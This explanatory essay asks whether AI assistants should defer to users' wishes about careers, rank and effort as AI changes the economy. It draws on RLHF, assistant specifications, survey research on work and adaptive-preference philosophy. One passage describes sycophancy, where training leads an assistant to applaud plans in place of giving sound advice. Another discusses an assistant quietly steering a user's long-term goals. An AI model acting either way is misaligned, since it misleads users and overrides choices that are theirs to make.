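# Should AI assistants defer to people's preferences about work when AI is removing the conditions that formed them?

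## What does it mean for an assistant to defer to someone's wishes about work?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions, gives advice and carries out tasks. It defers to a user when it lets what they say they want decide what it does, whether or not it would have advised the same. This raises no difficulty for most requests, but wishes about work are harder. People formed their ideas about career, rank and effort in economies where skilled labour was scarce and income depended on having a job, and AI is changing both conditions. Someone may therefore ask an assistant to help them pursue a wish while AI is weakening the original reason for it. Philosophers debated such wishes long before AI assistants existed, mostly as adaptive preferences, which people develop by coming to want what is available to them.

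Ordinary preferences about work can concern a career, standing, or doing something by one's own effort. A law student, for example, wants help to reach partnership at a large firm, which comes after many years of junior work. A manager wants help to win a promotion over his colleagues. Economists call rank a positional good because its value depends on how much of it one has compared with others, and if he gets the post, his colleagues don't. A translator wants to write every first draft by hand and have the assistant only check it, although the assistant could produce the draft in seconds.

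### How an assistant comes to follow preferences

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, and much of that training uses human judgments. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such picks to train a reward model, a second system that scores answers, and then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly.

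The step from picks to scores needs an assumption about how people choose. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the usual one is that people choose better options more often, but noisily: the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value. For two answers A and B with values U(A) and U(B), that gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(A) - U(B))}}$$

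where β measures how reliable the rater is. At β = 0 the rater is tossing a coin; as β grows, the rater almost always picks the more valuable answer. With β = 1, an answer worth one point more wins about 73% of the time, and an answer worth three points more wins about 95%. Training runs this backwards, looking for the scores that make the recorded picks most likely.

An assistant built this way follows people's preferences in one sense, but those people are raters who are strangers to the law student, and nobody asked them what they want from their own lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters mostly make "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, such as how well an answer follows the instructions. These judgments need not reflect what the raters want, just as a judge at a dog show can rank terriers without wanting one. The assistant learns from the ratings a general habit of giving answers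 that raters call helpful. If raters like answers that applaud a plan, training will favour applause over good advice, a failing that researchers call sycophancy. The ratings also don't record how deeply a preference is held. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that the method treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste in exactly the same way.

Developers still use preference data. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it pays crowd workers for "preference selection", and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training text. Some developers have language models generate some of the preferences, as Li (2026) describes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*.

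Developers use written rules as well as ratings. Anthropic trains its models towards a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document, the *Model Spec* (2025), which it revised in August 2026. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it trains its models towards the document and tests them against it with a set of scenarios, but concedes that they do not yet fully match it. The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them. A user's request counts unless it conflicts with an instruction from the application's developer or from OpenAI, and users can change many default behaviours simply by asking.

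The individual comes in only after all this, through what she types and what the product keeps about her. ChatGPT has custom instructions and memory, which OpenAI classes as product features outside the model. The translator could save an instruction that the assistant must never draft for her, and every later session would start from it. This is convenient, but the instruction stays the same even if her wishes change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls this a stationarity assumption, in which a personalised assistant takes the preferences it currently infers as its target and so misses later changes in the user or in the society around her.

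### What people say, what they choose, and what they would want on reflection

So far "preference" has covered several kinds of preference. A stated preference is what a person says they want. A revealed preference is what their choices show they want. A reflective preference is one they would still endorse after thinking about it and how they came to have it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel discusses a kind similar to the reflective preference, the informed preference, which is what someone would want if they were rational and informed. Informed and reflective preferences can differ, since the translator might know every relevant fact about her trade and still never have asked why drafting by hand matters to her.

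Suppose the law student says she wants partnership, but picks criminal defence whenever she has a free choice of course or summer job. It isn't obvious whether an assistant should believe her words or her choices. Stated preferences are fragile evidence because they can change with how a question is asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of experiments showing this effect. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical. The same student could easily give different answers on the same afternoon to "Do you want to make partner?" and "Do you want ten years of late nights for a chance at making partner?"

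Choices are no safer a guide to what people want. As Li observes, people act under constraints and trade one value against another, so what they do can differ from what they value. Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences have any authority over what an AI system ought to do, since satisfying them is at best a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy. He also notes that they give information only about choices people face in real life. This matters a good deal for work, because the student has chosen only in the labour market she has lived in so far, and her record can't show how she would choose in a very different one.

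Reflective preferences look like the better guide, but nobody can read them off a chat log. An assistant that acts on what the student *would* want on reflection is acting on its own guess about her, and she may reasonably resent the guess.

It also matters how deep a wish goes. Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into short-term wants, goals that serve as means, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. The manager's sentence "I want this promotion" could fit any of the first three. He may be reacting to a bad week, need the money for a mortgage, or think of himself as someone who leads. A better-paid job elsewhere would do as well if he wants the money, but probably not if the promotion is a matter of identity. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) draws a similar distinction between values, which are supposed to be what we really care about,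 and preferences, which depend on our current understanding of the options. A change in the economy alters the options first, and it is much less clear whether it should also change the values.

### Four things that go by the name of deference

People who argue about deference often mean different behaviours by it. The translator's case helps distinguish four kinds because her request is so precise.

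In the narrowest sense, an assistant defers to someone by carrying out their request. If a translator pastes in her draft and asks for the errors to be marked, the assistant marks them and leaves the rest alone, even if it could write a better translation itself.

Accepting the goal behind the translator's request requires more of the assistant, which must use that goal to decide whatever the request left open. Askell and colleagues distinguish a user's immediate desires from their final goals. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention the other bugs it notices. If the translator's goal is to keep her skill, the assistant should point out the faulty sentence and let her repair it. If she drafts by hand only because she thinks clients pay extra for it, she may prefer the corrected sentence straight away. An assistant can check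 the draft without accepting either goal, though it will probably check it less well. It can also accept a goal without judging it wise, just as a tax accountant can help a client buy a vineyard while thinking it will lose money.

Deferring can also mean keeping quiet about doubts. Suppose the translator has shared invoices showing that her rates are falling and that each job takes her twice as long as it would with a machine draft. An assistant that defers in this sense doesn't bring this up. It is hard to see how its silence helps her, and it could raise the problem in a sentence or two.

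Leaving the final decision to the person is a different kind of deference. The translator hears about the invoices and replies that she knows and wants to carry on. The assistant then goes back to checking drafts and doesn't keep raising the matter.

So the assistant can carry out her request, voice its doubts, leave the decision with her, and take no position on whether drafting by hand is worth it. Both companies' documents describe roughly this mixture. OpenAI wants its models to push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's interests, but to respect the user's final decision. Askell and colleagues want Claude to voice its concerns about a bug fix it disagrees with and then attempt the fix the user's way.

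Other mixtures are just as coherent. If the manager asks for an anonymous complaint about a rival, an assistant can refuse that request, keep helping him towards the promotion, and let him decide whether to seek the post at all. The law student's case is more difficult because "help me reach partnership" is less a request than a goal, and it involves years of small choices about which courses to take, which firm to join and which weekends to work. An assistant that helps her over months has to adopt the goal to do the job, and it will have many chances to change the goal without anyone noticing. OpenAI explicitly rules this out. The assistant may think about a user's long-term aims, but it must never pursue goals that the user's instructions neither state nor logically imply, so it may not decide that she would be happier as a public defender and start steering her applications that way.

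In the strict sense, an assistant defers when a person's stated wish settles what it does. This requires only that the assistant carry out the request, within the usual limits on harming others, and leave the decision with the person. It can still voice doubts. Much of the opposition to deference is really opposition to assistants keeping their doubts to themselves, and a defender of deference can oppose that too.

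### The argument for deferring less

The case against taking work preferences at their word runs in four steps:

1. A person's preferences deserve deference because they express what is good for that person, or because the person has chosen them.
2. Some work preferences are products of background conditions, such as scarce skilled labour or income tied to a job.
3. AI is removing those conditions.
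4. So those preferences deserve less deference.

"Less deference" could mean only that the assistant should voice doubts sooner, which hardly anyone would dispute. The stronger claim worth testing is that the wishes of the student, the manager or the translator no longer settle what the assistant should do, even when they have heard its doubts and still want the same thing.

The opening premise contains two different reasons to defer. The first is that deferring may be good for people's welfare. Economists have long used the satisfaction of preferences as a stand-in for how well people's lives go, and Li sets out the standard complaint that people can be misinformed or can have fitted their wishes to limited circumstances. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same complaint about AI systems that give users whatever their clicks suggest they want. The second reason is that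 the choice belongs to the person, and this can apply even when deferring doesn't serve her welfare. Partnership may be bad for the student and still be hers to pursue. The strength of the premise depends on whether an assistant may ever steer people for their own good, how a wish held at twenty-four should count against the same woman's wishes at forty, and where the wish came from. The fact that she chose it is a weaker defence if an assistant talked her into it.

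Whether background conditions produced some work preferences depends partly on evidence about what people want from work and how their economies shaped those wants. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whom Kanwal and Tran cite, proposed a mechanism that is at least plausible. He argued that the conditions people experience early in life shape their core values, and that a society's values shift as younger generations replace older ones. If he is right, values should lag behind the economy by decades, and many people will hold preferences that have outlasted the conditions that formed them. Whether such preferences count as adaptive in the philosophers' sense is a separate question.

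AI removes those conditions to different degrees in the three cases. Machine drafts clearly change the market in which the translator learned her trade, and a firm that needs less junior work may eventually need a different route to partnership. The manager's situation changes less, because a company with ten managers and one director's post can promote only one of them, with or without AI. A preference can also rest on an outdated belief. If the student wants partnership because she expects it to pay as much in 2045 as it does now, she may need a forecast more than she needs anyone to question her values.

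The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. It also requires the claim that a preference stops reflecting what is good for someone, or stops being their own choice, once the conditions that formed it are gone. Most of the philosophical dispute is about this claim, framed as the question of whether a preference loses its authority because of how it was formed.

The argument also assumes that deference depends on the preference having some merit, but deference may depend partly on doubts about letting an assistant overrule the preference. OpenAI reasons that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. It adds that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation. On this view, the assistant would be the wrong party to overrule the student's wish even if the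 wish were as outdated as the argument supposes.

The simplest reply to this argument is that every preference has a cause. Kanwal and Tran trace people's preferences to their upbringing, age, tools, and friends, and even to the act of being asked. If a wish could be discredited just because circumstances produced it, then every wish could be, including the wish for leisure or a slower life that a critic might prefer the student to have.

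Objecting only to preferences that have outlasted their causes, rather than to every preference that has a cause, still seems too broad. A man who learned to grow vegetables when food was scarce may still spend his Sundays in the garden now that the shops are full, and hardly anyone would think his preference deserved less respect for that. To treat the student's ambition differently, the critic has to find something else wrong with it. Perhaps it rests on a false belief, she lacked alternatives when she formed it, or she would disown it if she saw where it came from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from obvious how to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate ways for a person's values to change.

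## What do people want from work, and how did economic conditions shape those wants?

The argument for deferring less depends on the factual claim that economic conditions produced some of people's wishes about work. This claim can be tested in two ways. First, if people want careers only because they need the money, most of them should lose interest once they have a guaranteed income. Second, if scarce jobs or insecure incomes shaped their wishes, those wishes should differ between countries and decades where job scarcity or income security differed. Researchers have gathered plenty of both kinds of evidence about careers, but much less about rank and effort.

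### Would people keep working if they didn't need the money?

*The Function and Meaning of Work and the Job* (Morse and Weiss, 1955) asked a national sample of Americans whether they would keep working if they didn't need the money. About 80% said they would. Morse and Weiss concluded that people also work to avoid boredom, feel fulfilled and have company. Later researchers called this the lottery question because they usually asked people to imagine winning a lottery. When Vecchio (1980) revisited the study under the same title, most people still gave those reasons, but a larger share than before worked only for the money.

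By then the share who would keep working had dropped to about 72%. Researchers at Bowling Green State University extended the series to 2006 and found that the share fell slowly until 1994, then levelled off at about two-thirds, according to *How many Americans would keep working after winning the lottery?* (2011). In 2013, Gallup asked people to imagine having $10 million, and about two-thirds said they would still work, more than in its polls from 1997 to 2005. Brookings' *Money alone doesn't buy happiness, work does* (2018) reports 70%, from a long-running American survey that asks about having enough money to live comfortably for life. In Israel, Harpaz's *Expressing a wish to continue or stop working* (2002) found about 90% in both 1981 and 1993.

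For sixty years, most people surveyed have said they would keep working even if they didn't need the money, though the size of that majority varies by place and year. Telling a pollster this doesn't commit them to doing it, but evidence from actual lottery winners gives their answers some support. Winners for whom work was central to life were more likely to keep working, and those who did had won about $2.6 million on average.

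Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a price. Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India with the polling organisation More in Common. Those in work heard a series of offers of a guaranteed income in return for quitting their job. The offers began at 60% of their current salary and rose in steps of ten points to 120%, with benefits such as pensions unchanged. Jacobs models the lowest offer a person would accept, T*, as

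$$T^* = M + \frac{N_W - N_{NW}}{\alpha}$$

where M is her pay, N_W is everything besides money that she gets from the job, N_NW is what she would have of the same kind without it, and α is the value to her of an extra unit of money. Suppose the translator earns €40,000 a year, and the purpose and company her work gives her are worth €6,000 more to her than whatever she could find outside it. She should then hold out for €46,000, or 115% of her pay. If she could find equally good company and purpose elsewhere, she should leave for €40,000, and if the job made her miserable she should leave for less.

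About three-quarters of workers said they would quit their jobs if they still received their full salary, and a slight majority would quit for 80% of it. But one in five would not quit even for 120%, and this refusal was about as common among people on low incomes (21%) as among those on high ones (22%).

Some people might refuse for financial reasons. The law student, for example, would be foolish to swap a future partner's income for 120% of a trainee's salary. Jacobs checked for this and found that workers under thirty, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, asked for less than workers over fifty-five. Hopes of higher pay may explain some refusals, but probably not most.

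Two-thirds of Americans would work after a windfall, while three-quarters of Jacobs's respondents would quit their job if guaranteed their salary. But the lottery question is usually about working at all, whereas Jacobs asked about leaving a particular job. Jacobs also asked respondents how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income. Many would look for other paid work or start a business, including 39% of those who cared most about pay. People seem less attached to the job they have than to having some kind of work.

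### Guaranteed jobs or guaranteed income

Several recent polls have asked people to choose between a society that guarantees jobs and one that guarantees incomes. In a 2026 survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, reported in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 52% preferred guaranteed jobs and 39% a guaranteed income. Those who chose jobs mostly talked about purpose, identity and companionship. However, they were choosing a better kind of job than most respondents had. The survey described the guaranteed jobs as having shorter hours and better conditions, and only 27% of respondents thought their own job met their standard for a good one. The sample was also young and recruited online, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to world opinion.

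Perrigo (2026), in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*, quotes Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge and interprets the same result differently. She thinks people trust their own ability to get ahead through work more than they trust an AI economy to pay them a steady income. If she is right, part of the preference for jobs is a preference for security, and that part could shrink if people came to trust the income.

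Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans about a world where machines do nearly all paid work. Young respondents were keener than most on being free to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30% of them welcomed it. Most respondents thought jobs provide dignity and purpose, and more wanted the government to guarantee jobs than an income.

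People without jobs are better placed to say what they miss about work. In *What Do Unemployed Workers Want*, Lehner (2026) analysed a 2021 telephone survey of 1,215 unemployed people in Austria. Interviewers described two schemes: a publicly funded job for anyone out of work for over a year, and an unconditional income for everyone. They told each respondent one of three monthly amounts, chosen at random.

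| Monthly payment | Support guaranteed jobs | Support guaranteed income |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 (about the average unemployment benefit) | 73% | 53% |
| €1,500 (a low wage) | 88% | 63% |
| €2,000 (a living wage) | 91% | 71% |

The guaranteed job had more support than the guaranteed income at every level, but most people supported both and hardly anyone supported only the income. Respondents were much more willing to take a guaranteed job themselves when it paid more than the average benefit. Lehner randomised the amounts, so he can attribute the extra support to better pay. He can't attribute the gap between the schemes to work alone, because the guaranteed income would have replaced existing benefits, while the job would have been added to them. A cautious person might therefore have preferred the job without caring much about work.

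### What a job supplies besides pay

Lehner's explanation for the appeal of jobs comes from Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist who studied the Austrian village of Marienthal after its textile factory closed around 1930. She and her colleagues thought people with so much free time might use it. Instead, the villagers borrowed fewer library books and lost track of their days. Jahoda later distinguished a job's manifest function, paying a wage, from its latent functions, which nobody designed it to have. A job divides up the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a recognised place in society and keeps them active.

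In 1984 Jahoda wrote, "We need work under humane conditions to be fully human" (quoted in Lehner). This seems to be a claim about human nature, and she also makes one about institutions. In her account, people need structure, company and purpose, and in industrial societies the job happens to be the institution that supplies all three to nearly everyone, whether or not they seek them. A monastery or a large farming household might also supply them. Marienthal's villagers lost most of their income along with their jobs, so poverty surely explains some of their apathy.

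Later evidence supports Jahoda's separation of pay from the other things people get from work. IFOW, a British institute that studies work, reports almost no correlation between how much people earn and how meaningful they find their jobs. People are more likely to find meaning where they can use their skills and take initiative. Still, in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), the economist Daniel Susskind warns against treating the link between work and meaning as universal, since his review of the literature found that it varies a great deal among today's workers and over time.

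### Do career wishes follow the economy?

The most direct evidence that economic conditions shape what people want from work comes from repeated surveys. In *Work Values in the United States*, Kalleberg and Marsden (2019) tried to separate the effects of age, generation and survey period on what Americans want from a job. Period mattered most consistently. In recent decades Americans have given more weight to security, high income and chances of advancement, which Kalleberg and Marsden think is consistent with those things having become harder to get.

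This finding fits poorly with Inglehart's theory, under which values should lag decades behind the economy. If the period people live in affects what they want from work more than their generation does, people of all ages revise their wishes as conditions change, and fewer wishes will be left over from an earlier economy. But Kalleberg and Marsden studied broad ratings of job rewards. A translator who has drafted by hand for thirty years may be slower to revise her attachment to working that way than her opinion of job security.

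Comparisons between countries point the same way. Jacobs sorted workers by what they rated as most important in a job. In the United States, 38% put pay and benefits first, compared with 19% in Denmark, where the state gives far more support to people who lose their jobs. It makes sense that people think less about pay when less depends on it. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that welfare caused the difference.

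Jacobs also asked workers how likely AI was to replace them. Those who thought it more likely would quit for a smaller guaranteed income. The amount they would accept was lower by about two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. Perhaps the prospect of losing a job makes people value it less, or makes them more willing to take a safe offer. Jacobs points out that pessimists may also both expect the worst from AI and accept less money.

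### The wish for rank

In the best-known experiment on rank, published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead of everyone else. Respondents cared least about position in holiday time, and most wanted more weeks off even if others got more still.

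The contrast with holidays suggests that people care about rank mainly where others can see it or where it gets them something. Income plausibly fits both conditions, since the highest earners can outbid others for a house near a good school. But a sample from one American university can't show whether people learned to care about rank from scarcity or would care in any economy.

In Jacobs's survey, about 17% of the workers he classified put status first, and they would give up their jobs for the smallest share of their salary. Among the status-first workers who accepted an offer of guaranteed income, half would take 60%, the lowest amount offered, while workers who valued the job for its own sake typically wanted 80%. About 55% of the status-first group would use the income to look for other paid work or start a business, and Jacobs suggests that many saw it as a cushion while they sought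 a more prestigious position.

Jacobs classed 22% of workers in Denmark as status-seekers, compared with 11% in the United States, the opposite of what one would expect if insecurity made people seek status. The figures need some care because he put each worker in only one group, so the other groups must be larger wherever fewer people put pay first. Even so, they don't support the idea that a guaranteed income would stop people from wanting to be ahead of others.

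The way people earn rank changes with the economy. In 1899 the economist Thorstein Veblen described a leisure class that gained standing by visibly not working and would have lost it by taking a salaried job. The manager ties his standing to a promotion because he lives in a society that ranks people largely by their jobs. In a different economy he might want to be ahead just as much but pursue it in another way.

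### The wish to do things by one's own effort

People admire effort even when it achieves nothing. Jared Celniker, Azim Shariff and colleagues showed this in *The Moralization of Effort* (2023), a set of eight studies with about 5,500 participants. In one scenario, software takes over a man's job, but he is still paid under his contract. Participants thought him more moral if he kept doing the work than if he took the money and went home. The researchers found similar admiration for effort in South Korea and France. They think people treat effort as a sign that somebody would make a good partner, which would explain why people admire it even when it is useless. If so, admiring effort would be useful in any society where people must decide whom to trust, even one with cheap machine labour.

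Max Weber gave a historical explanation of the duty to work in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905). Calvinists believed that God had already decided who would be saved and that nothing they did could change his decision. Anxious to know their fate, they took success in a worldly occupation as a sign that they were saved, so hard work and thrift became duties. Weber argued that these habits helped modern capitalism grow. The religious belief later faded, but the duty to work survived because people now had to compete to make a living.

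If Weber was right, the respect for hard work has already outlasted the conditions that produced it, and those conditions were more religious than economic. His critics have mostly attacked the link he drew between Protestantism and prosperity. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found in 2009 that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were richer, but that better schooling could explain this, since Luther had wanted everyone to read the Bible. This leaves open whether Protestants also valued work more. Many people who aren't Protestant distrust idleness. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 75% of participants in Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country, agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and corruption. Only 10% of Buddhist participants agreed. Beliefs about idleness differed far more across cultures than the preference for jobs did, which suggests that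 many of the reasons people give for wanting work come from their culture.

Meanwhile, O'Bannon (2026) reports that 62% of American workers say working harder no longer leads to financial progress. The poll doesn't show whether these workers also admire effort less than they used to, because it covers only what they think effort earns.

People also don't want to do every task themselves. In 2025 Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers which of their tasks they would like AI agents to take over. The workers favoured automation for 46% of them, mostly to free up time for more valuable work. But AI may not take over the tasks people want to give up. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* that tasks which give workers happiness or a sense of agency may be disproportionately exposed to AI. A translator who gladly hands over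 her invoicing but insists on writing her own drafts, the task AI does best, is therefore quite typical.

People also care who gets the credit. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed participants identical creative work, attributed either to AI or to a human. The attribution alone affected how much meaning participants found in a task and how much effort they would put in. *AI Takes the Meaning First* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a related effect, modelled by the economist Joshua Gans, in which a worker's task can lose meaning as soon as she learns that a machine could do it. So the satisfaction of doing something oneself may depend partly on being needed. This is the best reason to think that AI could undermine people's desire to make an effort as well as the rewards for it.

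### How much would survive a different economy?

The evidence is fairly clear that economic conditions affect how much people care about pay, security and promotion. Americans came to value these more in the decades when they were probably harder to get, and better pay made Lehner's respondents more willing to work. There is much weaker evidence that economic conditions created the wish to work, to be well regarded by others or to make an effort. In every decade with figures, most people would keep working even if they didn't need the money, and people in quite different societies admire effort. Some lasting need probably explains this. Jahoda's list, which covers the things a job provides rather than paid work itself, is a reasonable guess at what that need includes.

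*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) sets out a common reply to worries about automation, which is that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities. Jacobs's respondents give this some support, since 57% of those who valued their work for its own sake said they would turn to volunteering or caring for others. But this is easier to say than to do, and the people of Marienthal mostly didn't organise activities even though they had plenty of time.

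Nearly all of this research is cross-sectional: it records different people's answers at one moment. It can't show whether a job made someone value purpose or whether she chose the job because she already valued it. Jacobs concedes that workers in dull or insecure jobs may have learned to care only about the pay. Repeating a survey every few years shows how the average answer changes, but not how a person's wishes change with her circumstances. Researchers would have to follow the same people before and after AI took over their work, ideally with their incomes intact, so that losing the job didn't also mean becoming poor.

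Everyone in these surveys, including the one in five who would refuse 120% of their salary, grew up in a society that expected most adults to have a job, so we can't tell from their answers what people would want if they had never expected to need one.

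## What is an adaptive preference, and are wishes about work of that kind?

Philosophers have used the term "adaptive preference" since the early 1980s. A definition that covered every wish someone has fitted to her options would be too broad to be useful, because people adjust their wishes this way all the time and mostly should. Michael Cholbi's *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference* (2018) gives the example of a favourite coffee shop closing, where the sensible response is to stop wanting to go there. The writers who made the idea influential defined it more narrowly, but their definitions differ, so a wish can be adaptive under one and not under another.

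### Elster's fox

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and walks off saying they were sour. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to object to utilitarianism, understood as the view that societies should satisfy people's wants as fully as possible. On that view, the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

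Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, had already described how this happens. Someone wants a thing she can't get, and wanting it is hard to live with. Without deciding to, she comes to think less of the thing, and the tension eases. Elster calls this a causal process that goes on "behind my back", and he thinks something like a drive regulates it. He compares it to the way people reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash.

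Elster uses the example of a missed promotion to distinguish adaptive preferences from two other responses. A man who doesn't get the post may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability. Elster calls this mistaken belief about the situation rationalisation. The man may instead decide that the top job isn't worth having anyway, which is sour grapes, the adaptive preference. Or he may notice that the lesser job leaves his evenings free and change his life to make good use of them, which Elster calls character planning.

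Stoics and Buddhists recommend character planning, in which a person sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets about changing what she wants. Elster thinks she can do this without losing any autonomy. Character planning can look just like adaptation, since both leave people wanting what they can have, but he offers two ways to tell them apart. Planners mostly learn to think better of what they have, while people who adapt think worse of what they missed. People who adapt also tend to end up wanting even less than they could get.

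People also change their minds because they learn something. Elster takes a case from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a farm labourer is reluctant to move to the city but might come to like it once there. If he does, he may have found out what city life offers, or he may just have got used to it. Elster's test is whether the change reverses when the labourer goes back to the farm. If he then prefers the farm again, his preference was adaptive, because it changed with his situation, but if he still prefers the city, he probably learned something. Elster doesn't treat this reversibility test as decisive, because an addict's new taste can also survive a change of surroundings, and people sometimes lose a preference they acquired by learning.

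Another of his tests concerns freedom. If someone wants to do a thing, is free to do it, and knows that she is equally free not to, Elster holds that necessity can't have shaped her want. He also suggests, tentatively, a formal condition. Let *x* P₁ *y* mean that she strictly prefers *x* to *y* when she has one set of options, and let P₂ mean the same for another set. If her preferences are autonomous, there should be no pair for which

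$$x\,P_1\,y \quad \text{and} \quad y\,P_2\,x$$

On one test for adaptive preferences, losing an option may make someone indifferent to it but shouldn't reverse their preference between two options. A fox who loses the grapes may become indifferent to them, but if he used to prefer raspberries to strawberries, he shouldn't now prefer strawberries. A lawyer who prefers practising to teaching, but switches as soon as firms stop hiring, fails this test. So does a lawyer who switches because he tries teaching and loves it, so we would still have to ask whether he would go back to practising if firms were hiring again.

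### The Industrial Revolution

Elster applied these ideas to a change in the economy. He asked whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. Historians had argued about wages, mortality and employment, and Elster pointed out that people's wants may have changed too. He then supposed, for the sake of argument, that industry made people want more and left some of them frustrated. Some invented numbers for total satisfaction make his case easier to follow:

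| | Before industry | Industrial society | Industry with its benefits more widely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the old wants | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| With the new wants | 3 | 6 | 9 |

In Elster's example, people in a pre-industrial society prefer it to two more industrial ones. After industrialization, they would hate to go back and want industry to go further, yet their satisfaction has fallen from 10 to 6 because they now want so much more. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to prefer the old society. A utilitarian who looks only at how people rank the options can't recommend anything, because the old and new rankings conflict. Elster accepts neither answer. He thinks a gain in autonomy can outweigh a loss of satisfaction, and he agrees with Friedrich Engels that the old rural life, however cosy, was not worthy of human beings.

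Elster's example of British workers is closer to a thought experiment than to history, because he doesn't show that they had adaptive preferences before the factories came. He also admits that workers might have been frustrated because they overestimated their chances of getting ahead, rather than because they wanted more, and he sees no simple way to tell the two apart.

In Elster's terms, the workers in this story are released from adaptation. When a person with adaptive preferences gets new options, she may adapt again to those, or she may stop adapting altogether. The clearest evidence of release is that she wants something better than anything she can get. Contentment without work would therefore be poor evidence for the view that AI had released people by freeing them from wanting careers, because people who had merely adapted again would be content too.

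### Wanting too little

In his Cambridge lectures, *The Standard of Living* (1985), Sen described a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, political propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen argues that the man's happiness doesn't mean he is doing well, and concludes that happiness can't be the only measure of how well people live.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum met people in roughly this position in India. In *Women and Human Development*, she describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest or even get upset, because she knew this was how things were and would be. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked to severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently hadn't thought of themselves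 as malnourished or felt angry about their situation until a government programme reached them. Afterwards they went to the local government to demand water and electricity.

Nussbaum thinks that habit, fear, low expectations and injustice can deform what people want, and that a country shouldn't base its constitutional principles on such wants. To identify them, she uses a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as being safe from violence. If people don't want something on the list for themselves, she looks for the cause.

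Sen and Nussbaum care how badly off a person is, while Elster cares only how her wish came about. For example, Sen counts the man whom propaganda has made content as a case of adaptation, but Elster puts deliberate manipulation in a separate category, because adaptation in his sense comes from within the person. Jayamma isn't much like the fox, because nothing in Nussbaum's account suggests that she ever tried for a promotion, failed, and then decided that promotions were worthless.

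Jayamma's preferences may not have changed at all. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Hugh Breakey, a philosopher at the University of Queensland, distinguishes changed preferences from resignation. Resigned people still want things, but they have learned from experience that nothing they do will help, or that their wishes don't count. If Jayamma would have accepted a man's wage as soon as someone offered it, she wanted better pay but didn't expect to get it.

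### Khader's definition

Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on development and women's empowerment, doesn't think all such cases fit Elster's account, and she thinks a definition has to mention what is good for people. Ingrid Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes Khader's 2011 definition, which has three parts. The preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in good ones. Elsewhere in her 2011 book, Khader words the last part differently, saying that people might be persuaded to change the preference if they examined it and had better conditions. She keeps "basic flourishing" vague on purpose, since people from different cultures agree more about the basics of a good life than about its other parts.

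The fox has no adaptive preference on this definition, because he can flourish without grapes. But a woman who regularly goes hungry so that her husband can eat may well have one, even if she has thought her preference through and formed it consciously.

Khader also warns against seeing adaptive preferences everywhere. According to Robeyns, she describes three mistakes observers make. They may attribute a choice to someone's psychology when the real cause is a lack of options. They may misread a trade-off, in which someone gives up one part of a good life to protect another. Or they may fail to recognise a good life because it belongs to a different culture or class. An assistant that sees only a few paragraphs about someone's job could easily make any of these mistakes.

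### The student, the manager and the translator

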